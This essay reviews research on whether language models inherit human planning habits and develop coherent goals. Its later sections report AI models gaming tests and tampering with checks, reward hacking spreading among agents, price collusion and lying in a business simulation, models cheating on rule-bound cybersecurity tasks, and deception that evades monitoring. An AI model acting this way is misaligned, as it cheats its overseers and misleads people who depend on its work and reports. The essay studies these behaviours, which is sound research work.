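GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B scored higher than people during the game but lower on the test. They tended to find a recipe that worked, usually an easy one, and keep making the same potion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Centaur scored poorly throughout. Other researchers had trained Centaur further on data from psychology experiments to predict human behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly all the recipes and came closest to choosing like a person, but its runs varied much less than people did.

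People also often tried ingredients in the order they appeared on the screen. This saves effort because the player has to remember only the last combination tried, so it is less useful to models that can reread their earlier turns. No model did this the way people did, even when the researchers cut the record of earlier turns to mimic human memory.

The models mostly didn't choose goals the way people do. As with research questions, the reason may be that text records too little about how people choose. But Centaur had extra training on people's choices and still didn't match them. Reinforcement learning could have taught GPT-5 to repeat whatever succeeds. Molinaro and colleagues call the repetition reward hacking, which means exploiting an easy source of reward instead of doing what was intended. However, nobody had asked GPT-5 to maximise successes. The researchers didn't test what caused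 the repetition.

The models may also have done worse than they could, since GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Asking it to reason step by step narrowed the gap between the game and the test, but left its choice of potions largely the same. Telling GPT-5 and Gemini to act as human participants had little effect on how closely they resembled people.

### The pull of a useless key

A model with a clear goal can still be drawn towards something that only looks like a goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20B, a smaller relative of the model Bose tested, navigate mazes drawn in text. In some mazes, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it always succeeded.

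The researchers then removed the door but left the key, so fetching it only wasted moves. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. In another maze, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in an identical maze without a key.

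Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that this association competed with its instructions. Most stories and games don't mention a key unless someone will need it. If they are right, the model inherited a habit and copied a pointless step, like the infants who tapped the box.

However, the model may have picked up the key because it followed the prompt too closely. The prompt contained a long explanation that keys open doors, emphasis on the rule that the agent must get the key before opening a door, and an example maze with both. Renaming the key as a pebble while keeping the rules the same would help separate the two explanations, because a tendency that came from stories and games should then weaken. It would also help to know how often people pick up the key. Someone who can't see what comes next might sensibly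 take it just in case, but the model could see the whole maze.

### Do biases come from pretraining?

These studies compare finished models, so they can't show whether a bias came from pretraining or later. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate the two by swapping the fine-tuning data of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Developers had already fine-tuned each model on its own set of example instructions and responses, so the researchers fine-tuned each model on both sets. They repeated everything three times because chance also affects training, and measured 32 biases in the resulting models.

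Models tended to have more similar biases when they had started from the same pretrained model than when they had been fine-tuned on the same examples. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are more compact and distinct. Grouping by pretrained model gave 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data gave 0.028, and random grouping gave 0.014. Pretraining therefore mattered more, but the groups overlapped a lot. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

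This doesn't show that the biases came from human text, because T5 and OLMo differ in their design and in what they learned to predict, as well as in their training text. Copying people also can't be the whole explanation, because both models learned largely from human writing but sometimes erred in opposite directions. After their original fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.17 on the certainty effect, people's tendency to favour a sure thing more than the odds justify, while OLMo scored −0.13, the reverse of the human bias. Most versions of each model kept their direction after the swap.

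Fine-tuning also did more than the comparison of groups suggests. Before fine-tuning, both models scored close to zero on the certainty effect and on two measures of whether they judged arguments by how believable the conclusions were. Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency that fine-tuning brings out. That is possible, but fine-tuning may instead create a bias whose direction depends on the starting model. The experiment didn't vary reinforcement learning, which now plays a large part in how models plan.

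Training two copies of the same model on different text from the start would be a much better test, but Itzhak and colleagues rejected it as too costly.

### Whose planning habits?

If models inherit planning habits, they inherit them from the people who write most of their training text. These people mostly come from societies with formal schooling, and a large share write in English. A herder in Kunene who plans a day with the goats leaves no written record. Much of the planning that children learn by helping their families, as Rogoff describes, never gets written down either.

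Prompting one model in different languages is a rough way to test whether the source matters. The training text stays the same, but the prompt's language probably changes which parts of it the model draws on most. Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang reported in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE gave more weight to relationships and context in their answers when prompted in Chinese than when prompted in English. Psychologists have found similar differences between Chinese and American people. However, the study tested values and styles of thinking and did not ask the models to make plans.

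In 2024, Ali Goli and Amandeep Singh tested something closer to planning by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later. Both models were less patient than people. They were more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, which often use the present tense for future events. German speakers, for example, can say the equivalent of "it rains tomorrow" where English speakers usually say "it will rain". The economist Keith Chen reported in 2013 that people who speak such languages save more.

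The models may have picked up a real difference in how German and English speakers write about the future. But the human difference may not come from grammar, or be as large as it first seemed. As in the studies of past crop yields, neighbouring countries may not be independent evidence, and when Chen and others adjusted in 2015 for how languages are related, the link weakened. Models are also trained on far less text in some languages than in others, which could affect their answers for reasons unrelated to patience. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest until someone repeats it with current models.

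### How each habit does on the test

The last column of this table rates the evidence that models inherited each habit, which is often weaker than the evidence that they show it.

| Habit | In people | In models | Likely source | Evidence of inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting one's own time | Usually too short | Usually too long in leading models | Human durations in text, and no knowledge of their own speed | Weak for durations, none yet for optimism |
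| Sticking with a failing investment | Common, especially after one's own choice | Rare when deciding alone, common in some role-play and in pairs | Prompts that call for it | Mostly negative |
| Continuing down a dead end | Common | Slight in most models, severe in one | Learning to continue text | Weak |
| Accepting a suggested answer | Common | Common, but not in some Claude models | Preference training | Weak |
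| Choosing goals | Varied, with practice in rotation | Often one easy goal repeated | Possibly reinforcement learning | Mostly negative |
| Fetching a useless key | Not tested | Sometimes | Stories and games, or the prompt | Suggestive |
| Being more patient in some languages | Disputed | Found in older models | Text in each language | Suggestive but old |

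## What pushes people and models towards coherent goals

Habits copied from different people need not fit together. Someone may learn from a grandmother to save every penny and from friends to buy drinks for the whole table, and follow both habits on the same evening. An agent's choices are coherent when they are consistent with one another and over time, so that they could all serve one stable set of preferences. An agent is goal-directed to the degree that pursuing an outcome explains its behaviour across changing circumstances.

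A coherence pressure is any process that rewards consistent choices or penalises inconsistent ones. If these pressures are strong enough, they should move both people and models from a mix of copied habits towards stable goals. Without strong enough pressure, a model could plan as well as a person and still not pursue any one goal for long.

### Money pumps and sure losses

Suppose someone prefers bicycle A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will always pay $1 to swap for a bicycle they prefer. If they start with A, a dealer can trade them C for A and $1, then B for C and $1, then A for B and $1. They now have their original bicycle and $3 less, and the dealer can repeat the cycle. Philosophers call this a money pump. Most people would notice before the cycle repeated, but they can lose in the same way without a dealer, as when a student loses years by repeatedly switching between three courses.

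Inconsistent beliefs can be just as costly. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain, and will bet at those odds. A bettor sells the forecaster one ticket for $60 that pays $100 if it rains, and another for $50 that pays $100 if it doesn't. The forecaster pays $110 and gets back $100 whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that a person is open to a Dutch book exactly when their probabilities break the rules of probability.

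In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a similar theorem about preferences between gambles. It has four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or values them equally.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: no outcome is so good or bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.
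- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which one the person prefers.

People who meet all four conditions choose as if they gave each outcome a score, called its utility, and maximised the expected score. Anyone who chooses this way also meets all four conditions. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that such theorems don't specify what the person is trying to achieve, so the beliefs and goals of someone who satisfies every condition "could be terrible."

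### Do the theorems predict agents with goals?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has used these theorems to predict that very capable AI agents will look to us as if they maximise expected utility. His reasoning is that an incoherent agent gives up things it values for nothing, so whatever makes agents more capable should tend to remove such losses.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that the theorems alone rule out no behaviour. A robot that only twitches, for example, maximises a utility function that gives 1 to every history of the world in which it twitches in exactly that way and 0 to all others. To get useful predictions from the theorems, one has to assume that the agent cares about outcomes such as money and bicycles, which is much of what the argument was meant to establish.

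Richard Ngo pointed out in 2019 that nobody faces exactly the same choice twice outside thought experiments, so an observer can always explain away an apparent reversal of preference. For example, the cyclist may enjoy trading, or prefer different bicycles on different days.

In 2021 Katja Grace argued that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour, even if they don't guarantee it. An agent that cares somewhat about outcomes and notices that its choices work against each other has a reason to change them.

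The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that agents can avoid sure losses without complete preferences. Suppose someone can't rank a job in Paris against one in Rome, even if the Paris job pays an extra 1,000. They might trade the better-paid Paris job for the Rome job, then trade that for the ordinary Paris job, and end up 1,000 worse off. They can avoid this without deciding whether Paris is better than Rome if they never take an option that is worse than one they have already turned down.

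The critics seem right about the logic, but their objections don't refute Grace's claim. If they are right, the strength of the push towards coherence depends on how often an agent loses something by being inconsistent, and whether it learns from the loss. Thornley's rule also requires the agent to remember the options it turned down.

### What holds people to their plans

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that plans give people much of their stability. Someone who decides on Monday to cook for friends on Friday stops comparing this with going to the cinema. They start working out details, such as where to buy fish, and rule out conflicting options, such as a late meeting on Friday. Bratman thinks people need plans because they don't have time to reconsider everything constantly, and because they and others need to rely on what they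 will do. This is also why plans should be consistent, since a plan to cook on Friday is no use to someone who also plans to spend that evening on a train.

Shared plans add demands from other people. If two friends cook together, one can't quietly switch from fish to lamb after the other has bought white wine. Plans also help people who can't rank their options. Someone torn between Paris and Rome can choose Rome and stick with it.

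Promises measurably affect behavior. In a 2006 experiment by Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg, some people could send a message to a partner who was deciding whether to trust them. About two-thirds of those who could send a message then chose the option that benefited the partner, compared with under half of those who couldn't.

Having to give reasons has mixed effects. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review that people think more carefully if they expect to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. But people who have already committed to a position tend to look for justifications. Reputation can also help or hurt. Friends rely more on a cook who keeps promises, but a cook who fears seeming fickle may stick with a bad menu.

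Markets are the closest thing to a real money pump. In an experiment John List published in 2003, people at a sports-card show received one of two collectables of similar value and could swap it for the other. About half would be expected to swap if the item they were given didn't affect which one they preferred. Nearly half of the professional dealers swapped, but fewer than a quarter of the ordinary collectors did. Collectors with more trading experience were more likely to swap.

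### How consistent people's choices are

Economists often test coherence by changing prices and watching what people buy. Suppose someone has 10 to spend on each day of a weekend.

| Day | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Basket bought | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday | 1 | 2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | 8 |
| Sunday | 2 | 1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | 8 |

On Saturday the shopper could have bought Sunday's basket and had 2 left over, so they seem to prefer Saturday's. On Sunday they could have bought Saturday's basket but chose the other, which suggests the reverse. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices like these can come from one stable ranking exactly when they contain no such contradiction, either between two baskets or through a longer chain of them.

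Afriat's consistency score measures how serious the contradictions are. It is the largest fraction to which one can shrink all the budgets without leaving a contradiction. Here the contradiction disappears once each budget falls from 10 to 8, so the score is 0.8. A fully consistent shopper scores 1. A score of 0.8 is commonly interpreted to mean that the shopper wastes up to 20% of their money, though some economists dispute this.

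William Harbaugh, Kate Krause and Timothy Berry (2001) gave children and students eleven choices between combinations of snacks and juice. Only about a quarter of the 7-year-olds were fully consistent, compared with just over 60% of both the 11-year-olds and the undergraduates. Consistency in simple choices seems to improve a lot by age 11 and then level off. But 11-year-olds are more mature than 7-year-olds as well as more schooled, so the improvement may not be due to schooling.

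Syngjoo Choi and colleagues (2014) had more than 1,000 Dutch adults make 25 choices about how to divide money between two risky options. Their average consistency score was about 0.88. Richer, younger and better-educated people tended to be more consistent. People whose scores were one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth, after adjustment for factors such as income and education.

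Hyuncheol Bryant Kim and colleagues reported better evidence on schooling in 2018, from an experiment in Malawi. Some girls at secondary school were randomly assigned a year of financial support, which reduced absence and dropout. Four years later, the supported girls made more consistent choices than the others. Differences in the cognitive and other skills the researchers measured didn't explain this.

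James Banks and colleagues found no such effect among English adults. In 1972 England raised the school-leaving age from 15 to 16. People born just late enough to be affected got more education and higher incomes, but decades later their choices were no more consistent. Perhaps schooling matters more where many teenagers would otherwise drop out, or perhaps English adults who left school earlier caught up through experience.

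### What each stage of training rewards

Pretraining exposes a model to writing by people who have faced all these pressures. The writing may even be more coherent than its authors, because authors and editors remove contradictions. But authors disagree, and pretraining rewards a model for predicting all of them. Suppose three authors each have a consistent ranking of three cities.

| Author | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
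|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cleo | C | A | B |

Suppose a model imitates three authors. Ana ranks A over B over C, Ben ranks B over C over A, and Cleo ranks C over A over B. If the model always gives the majority answer, it will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A dealer could run a money pump on this model, charging it a little for each trade around the cycle, but not on any of the three authors. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in voting in the eighteenth century.

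A model that gives each answer as often as the authors do has a similar problem. If it gets the three questions in separate conversations, it gives the majority answer to all three with probability (2/3)³, or 8/27, and the minority answer to all three with probability 1/27. Both patterns are cycles, so its answers form a cycle a third of the time, compared with a quarter of the time if each answer were chosen by coin toss.

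The same model does better if all three questions come up in one conversation. Once it has written that A is better than B and B is better than C, only Ana's ranking fits, so the best prediction is that A is also better than C. A perfect predictor would never go on to write that C is better than A, because none of the authors would. Prediction therefore rewards consistency with the text so far, but not with what the model writes in other conversations.

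Preference training can push a model towards a single ranking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the standard method assumes raters' choices reflect an underlying score for each answer. Single scores can't represent a cycle, so if raters disagreed in the same way as the three authors, the best-fitting scores for A, B and C would be equal. If most raters tend to prefer the same answers, training favours one ranking even though not all raters share it.

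Developers also train models to have a stable character by rewarding answers that show the same traits across many topics. This comes closest to rewarding coherence for its own sake.

Reinforcement learning penalises inconsistency only where it lowers the score. A programming agent that undoes its own work may fail the tests, but one that recommends Python in one attempt and Rust in another isn't penalised if both programs work. Consistency does help the score in forecasting, because contradictory forecasts can't both be accurate. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which rewarding forecasts according to how events turned out also reduced contradictions between them, without directly rewarding consistency.

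Once a model is in use, its contradictions often go unnoticed, because two users who get opposite answers will probably never compare them. By contrast, someone who tells one friend that they love Rome and another that they hate it may be found out when the friends meet.

### Do models have consistent preferences?

Models' answers are more consistent than the three-author example might suggest. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeated questions with the outcomes in both orders to estimate how often each model preferred one to the other. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes.

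The researchers also gave each outcome a utility that fitted the model's choices. The larger the model, the better these utilities predicted its other choices. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

Models' preferences may be consistent partly because the people who wrote their training text agree about many things, and agreement doesn't produce cycles in preferences. Larger models also had utilities more similar to each other's, which Mazeika and colleagues suggest comes partly from overlapping pretraining text.

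Larger models were not more coherent in every way. GPT-4o showed hyperbolic discounting of future money, which is also common in people, and this pattern fitted larger models better than smaller ones. In a simple version, a person divides any sum by 1 plus the number of months until they get it. They prefer 100 now to 150 next month, because 150 divided by 2 is 75. But they prefer 150 in thirteen months (worth 10.7) to 100 in twelve (worth 7.7). They therefore plan to wait for the larger sum, then change their mind when the 100 becomes available.

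In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a stricter test of coherence. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. For example, ten minutes of happiness ranged from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness a person had ever felt. Models then chose repeatedly between each version and a fixed alternative, such as saving an alligator. As an outcome improves, a coherent model should never become less likely to choose it.

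Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of these comparisons met the standard. Yet when models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models, but larger models didn't reliably score higher. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3% and the larger GPT-5.4 scored 58.6%.

The results look worse than they are, because one small dip in any of the six steps counts as a failure. If dips were independent, an average pass rate of 59.5% would mean that models got about 92% of the steps right. Still, the failures show that a ranking that seems orderly can break down when the options change slightly.

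The lowest score, 10.1%, came from GLM-4.5 Base, a model with only pretraining. A later version of GLM-4.5 scored 79.5% without reasoning. MINT's *Incoherent Values?*, a summary from the lab where the study began, treats this gap as strong evidence that pretrained models contain many possible personas and later training selects among them. That would fit the three-author example. But the researchers scored the pretrained model using its exact probabilities, which can reveal tiny dips, and the others by counting 20 choices, which can hide them. The pretrained model's choices followed the general upward trend about as well as the others' did, so the real difference may be much smaller.

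Reasoning models were most consistent about saving lives and species (89%) and least consistent about personal freedom (39%). Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. This is plausible, but the study didn't vary the text.

Models can look very coherent on easier tests. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 averaged over 0.997 on Afriat's consistency score in a 2023 study, higher than people in similar tests, but the choices involved only two goods and relatively few budgets. A later study found that telling models to act as particular kinds of experts made them much less consistent.

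Models also contradict themselves about probabilities. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models to forecast events based on stock returns, then calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee from those forecasts. They found substantial incoherence, which irrelevant details in the prompt could make ten times worse.

### Do those preferences motivate anything?

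People often try harder for something they want more. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models do the same. They first worked out which outcomes each of seven models preferred, then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won.

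A panel of other models, which didn't see the promised outcomes, compared the entries and chose the one written for the more desirable outcome 51.2% of the time, close to chance. By contrast, entries written after an instruction to make a great effort won 76.8% of the time. Entries for harmful causes won 40.5% of the time against entries with no stated cause.

One reader of *Do LLMs Have Desires*, a post about the experiment, suggested that the models might have recognised the competition as fake. The author replied that harmful causes in the same prompts did affect quality. Another reader wondered whether the models were already doing their best, but the effort instruction shows that they could do better.

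The experiment is good evidence that these preferences don't work as incentives for effort, but it doesn't rule out that they influence what a model chooses to do, as in the question about the painting. It also had no human comparison, and people don't always write better for a cause they like.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether models make the same mistake every time. They ran each question at least 30 times and separated systematic error from inconsistency. For numerical answers, the calculation is

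average squared error = (average answer − right answer)² + variance

Suppose a recipe needs an oven at 180 degrees.

| Model's answers | Systematic error | Variance | Inconsistent share of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 200 | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| Half 160, half 200 | 0 | 400 | 100% |
| Half 180, half 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |

In the models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, errors were more inconsistent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The pattern also appeared when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, so question difficulty alone doesn't explain it. But giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the share of error due to inconsistency for most of them. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be partly a sign that an attempt is going badly.

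In the Qwen3 family, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger models on easy questions, but not on the hardest ones. Larger models' answers to the hardest questions didn't necessarily vary more, because the share also depends on systematic error. If systematic error falls from 100 to 10 while variance falls from 100 to 40, variance rises from 50% to 80% of the total, even though the model has become more consistent. The study also mostly used questions with right answers, so it measured how reliably models achieved a goal someone else had set, not whether they had stable goals of their own.

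### Keeping a goal during a long task

Goal drift is a gradual departure from an assigned goal. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated investment fund. A model told to maximise profits, for example, might receive emails and news stories meant to make it prioritise reducing emissions instead. The drift score was how far the share of the budget invested in line with the goal fell under such pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gave a score of 0.2.

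All four models drifted to some degree. When the prompt simply stated the profit goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling models that profit was their "one and only goal" reduced drift considerably. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift in newer models under the same kind of pressure. But several began to drift when they took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model, after it had drifted for 30 steps. GPT-5.1 was the only model tested that resisted consistently across versions of the experiment.

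In another test, the researchers reversed a model's instructions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing the old goal, while Sonnet with reasoning usually switched. The reason may be that prediction rewards consistency with the text so far, as with the models that kept searching down a false trail.

Models can also fail without anyone pushing them off course. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a test called Vending-Bench, in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models make money in most runs, but every model has some runs where it falls into a loop and rarely recovers. These failures have no clear connection to filling up the context window, which is the text a model can take into account at once.

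The newest models stay on task very well. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) had models build 3D video games from written descriptions, which took hours and typically around a thousand model calls. Another model reviewed a sample of the operations and judged that 100% of those by GPT-6 Astra, 99.7% of those by GPT-6.1 Sol and 96.1% of those by Kimi K3 still served the task.

On the largest games, Sol's adherence to its original plan fell from 100% in the first quarter of the run to 91.4% in the last. Nearly all of these departures still served the goal, typically because the agent was working on additions approved after it made the plan. This resembles the kind of plan Bratman describes, stable but open to revision. But nobody tried to talk these models out of their goal, so the results don't show that they would resist pressure to abandon it.

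### When actions don't follow from beliefs

A model can keep its goal and still choose a move that doesn't serve it. When Arghal and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20B in mazes, rotating or mirroring the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, did not detectably change its performance. This is good evidence of goal-directedness, since the model pursued the same outcome in different circumstances. But it was less accurate in larger and more complicated mazes.

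In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at 3,194 decisions by the same model in a maze with a key and a door. They used its internal activity to estimate where it believed it was in the maze, and its choices to estimate how much it valued each position. Under these estimates, the belief-action gap is the expected value of the best move minus that of the move the model made. If going left is worth 5 and going right is worth 3, a model that goes right has a gap of 2.

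The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The model's location became harder to detect in its internal activity after reasoning, so the smaller gap doesn't seem to come from representing the maze more clearly. However, part of the gap may come from errors in the estimated values, which predicted only 45% of moves in new positions, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions.

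Reasoning helped the model act consistently. It typically settled on a move about halfway through its reasoning, after changing its preferred move six times on average. But the researchers could change the preferred move by inserting a statement that the second-best move was correct. This always worked when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 70%, and worked 62.5% of the time even when that probability was at least 95%.

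### Which pressures people and models share

The pressures on people and models overlap only partly.

| Pressure | On people | On models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with what one has just said | Other people notice contradictions | Stronger in one way: prediction rewards it throughout pretraining |
| Succeeding at tasks | Fewer attempts, often with slow feedback | Stronger where reinforcement learning can score the result |
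| Keeping promises and shared plans | Other people remember and rely on them | Mostly limited to one task or conversation |
| Protecting a reputation | Affects the same person for years | Mostly affects how developers train later versions |
| Trading | People lose their own money | Mostly missing, since any losses usually fall on users |
| Deliberate instruction | Years of schooling, with mixed evidence on consistency | Character training, and possibly direct training for coherence |

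The biggest difference is that people have to live with their earlier choices. Someone who takes a job in Rome over one in Paris has to find a flat there, tell friends and perhaps learn Italian, which makes it harder to act next month as if they had chosen Paris. Most of a model's conversations have no such consequences for the next one. This could change if agents keep lasting memories and work with the same people for months, because those people could then hold them to what they said.

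Developers can also apply pressures to models that nobody could apply to a child. Andrews proposes generating large numbers of artificial choices, measuring how much a model's answers contradict each other, and penalising the contradictions during training. Nobody would have to decide which answers are right. A model trained this way might become more coherent than any of the people whose writing it learned from, but the penalty would not determine which goals its choices served.

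## What copied planning implies for the safety of AI agents

Schmied suggests that AI is probably somewhat less dangerous than many people in AI safety think, for three main reasons: we have no grounds to expect a simple core of agency, models are unlikely to plan unless planning is in their data or earns a reward, and training can correct planning directly, so hidden goals are less of a worry. Schmied admits not having thought much about these inferences and accepts that a ruthless AI is still possible.

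### Is there a simple core of agency?

The argument against a simple core is that people, the best example we have of general planners, plan over long periods with a collection of separate habits learned from others. If so, people give us no evidence that a compact, general planning procedure exists for AI training to find.

Both premises are shaky. Crows, rats and people playing unfamiliar games seem to look a few steps ahead without having copied this from anyone. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) also points to neural networks that started from random settings and reached superhuman skill at chess, shogi and Go by reinforcement learning alone, without seeing any human games. AlphaZero, the program that did this, uses the same short procedure for all three games. A network suggests moves and evaluates positions, a search uses those evaluations to look ahead,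 and the results train the network to evaluate better.

AlphaZero's planning works where the rules are fixed and known and the program can play millions of practice games, which isn't possible for something like running a company. So people may be weaker evidence for a simple core than many assume, but they aren't the only evidence.

### Rewards for plans that nobody intended

If planning is a behaviour, a model has to learn it from its data or its rewards. Schmied infers that it probably won't appear where neither supplies it. This is plausible but not very reassuring, because in ordinary training the text is full of plans and developers reward agents for finishing long tasks.

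Rewards can also favour plans that nobody meant to encourage. In a simulation that Marks and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.6 had to maximise a business's profit, and it colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to reduce its costs. Rewards can even produce plans without human plans to start from, as they did for AlphaZero.

Reinforcement learning can make a rare kind of cheating common. Suppose a programming agent starts out 1,000 times as likely to try to fix a bug as to tamper with the test that checks for it. Honest fixes pass half the time, scoring 0.5 points on average, while tampering always passes and scores 1. If β, which sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 0.05, reaching the optimum multiplies the odds of tampering by exp(0.5/0.05), or about 22,000, which makes tampering about 22 times as likely as an honest fix.

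If graders catch 60% of the tampering and give it no points, its average score is only 0.4. The factor is then exp(−0.1/0.05), or about 0.14, so tampering becomes rarer than before. Training corrects cheating when graders notice it often enough that it scores lower on average than not cheating.

### Can training correct hidden goals?

Inner misalignment means that a model trained towards one goal ends up pursuing another. One fear is that the model will contain a general planner that treats its developers' corrections as obstacles and finds ways around them. Schmied replies that planning is an observable behaviour, so feedback will reshape the planning instead of merely restricting it.

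Models write out many of their plans, but not all. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, planned a rhyme before it wrote the line leading up to it. Written reasoning also doesn't always determine what a model does next. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it reasoned that this was correct, then began its answer with "No".

Britain's AI Security Institute found a more worrying mismatch when it tested models on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions in its reasoning, which was useful for detecting cheating, and then took those actions anyway. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* adds that when researchers later asked the models about their cheating, the models called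 it wrong less than half the time.

The feedback also has to cover the plan itself. Much reinforcement learning scores only the result, so it penalises a bad plan only if the plan fails. Developers can also score the written reasoning, but this rewards whatever looks good to the grader, which could include a bad plan with a respectable explanation.

A model can learn to mislead people without writing as a character who lies. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write as a lying Alice or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know the answer, so a search for signs of lying might find nothing.

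Schmied is therefore right that developers can train planning directly, but only as far as they can see the plans and judge them correctly.

### The characters a model learns from text

Planning copied from humans can be unsafe, because people deceive each other, compete and seek power, and they write about all of this. A model can't predict stories about such behavior well without learning how people scheme. When Marks and colleagues gave a pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, the model wrote that David gave her a lukewarm reference because he wanted the job himself.

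Marks and colleagues think pretraining teaches a model to write as a huge range of characters, including real people, fictional villains and robots. Later training picks out and refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to. They call this the persona selection model. They predict how a training example will affect the model by asking what sort of character would respond that way.

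This explains a strange result from Betley and colleagues (2025). They trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and it also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Someone who secretly puts flaws in other people's code is probably malicious in other ways. The wider effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, as one would expect if writing it was then a sign of obedience instead of malice.

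Some evidence also comes from inside the models. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that strongly controlled this kind of wider misbehaviour. The same pattern appeared when the model processed quotes from morally questionable characters.

If this account is right, training deeply affects how a model plans, as Schmied says. But rewarding one bad behaviour by mistake can then also teach the model others.

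The characters a model can draw on include many badly behaved AIs, such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model's continuation gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. They think it extremely unlikely that training after pretraining had encouraged this goal. In 2026 Tice and colleagues varied how many descriptions of AI behavior a model saw in pretraining. The finished assistant behaved worse when more of the text described badly behaved AI, and better when more of it described well-behaved AI. Developers can therefore influence a model's conduct through the text it is pretrained on, as well as through rewards.

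Agents can also pick up bad habits from each other after training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, using six leading models and 20,111 agents, on cheating to pass an automated check. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

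Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Cheating also carried over to a new problem with no shared work to copy, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Like the preschoolers who watched adults persist, the agents were more likely to copy success than failure.

### Byrnes on approval

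Schmied disputes Steven Byrnes's example of the Swedish cake, but both think that people's long-term plans depend heavily on other people. Schmied emphasises learned patterns, while Byrnes emphasises an innate drive, which he calls Approval Reward in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025). This drive makes us feel good when someone we care about is pleased with us, and also when we only imagine that they would be.

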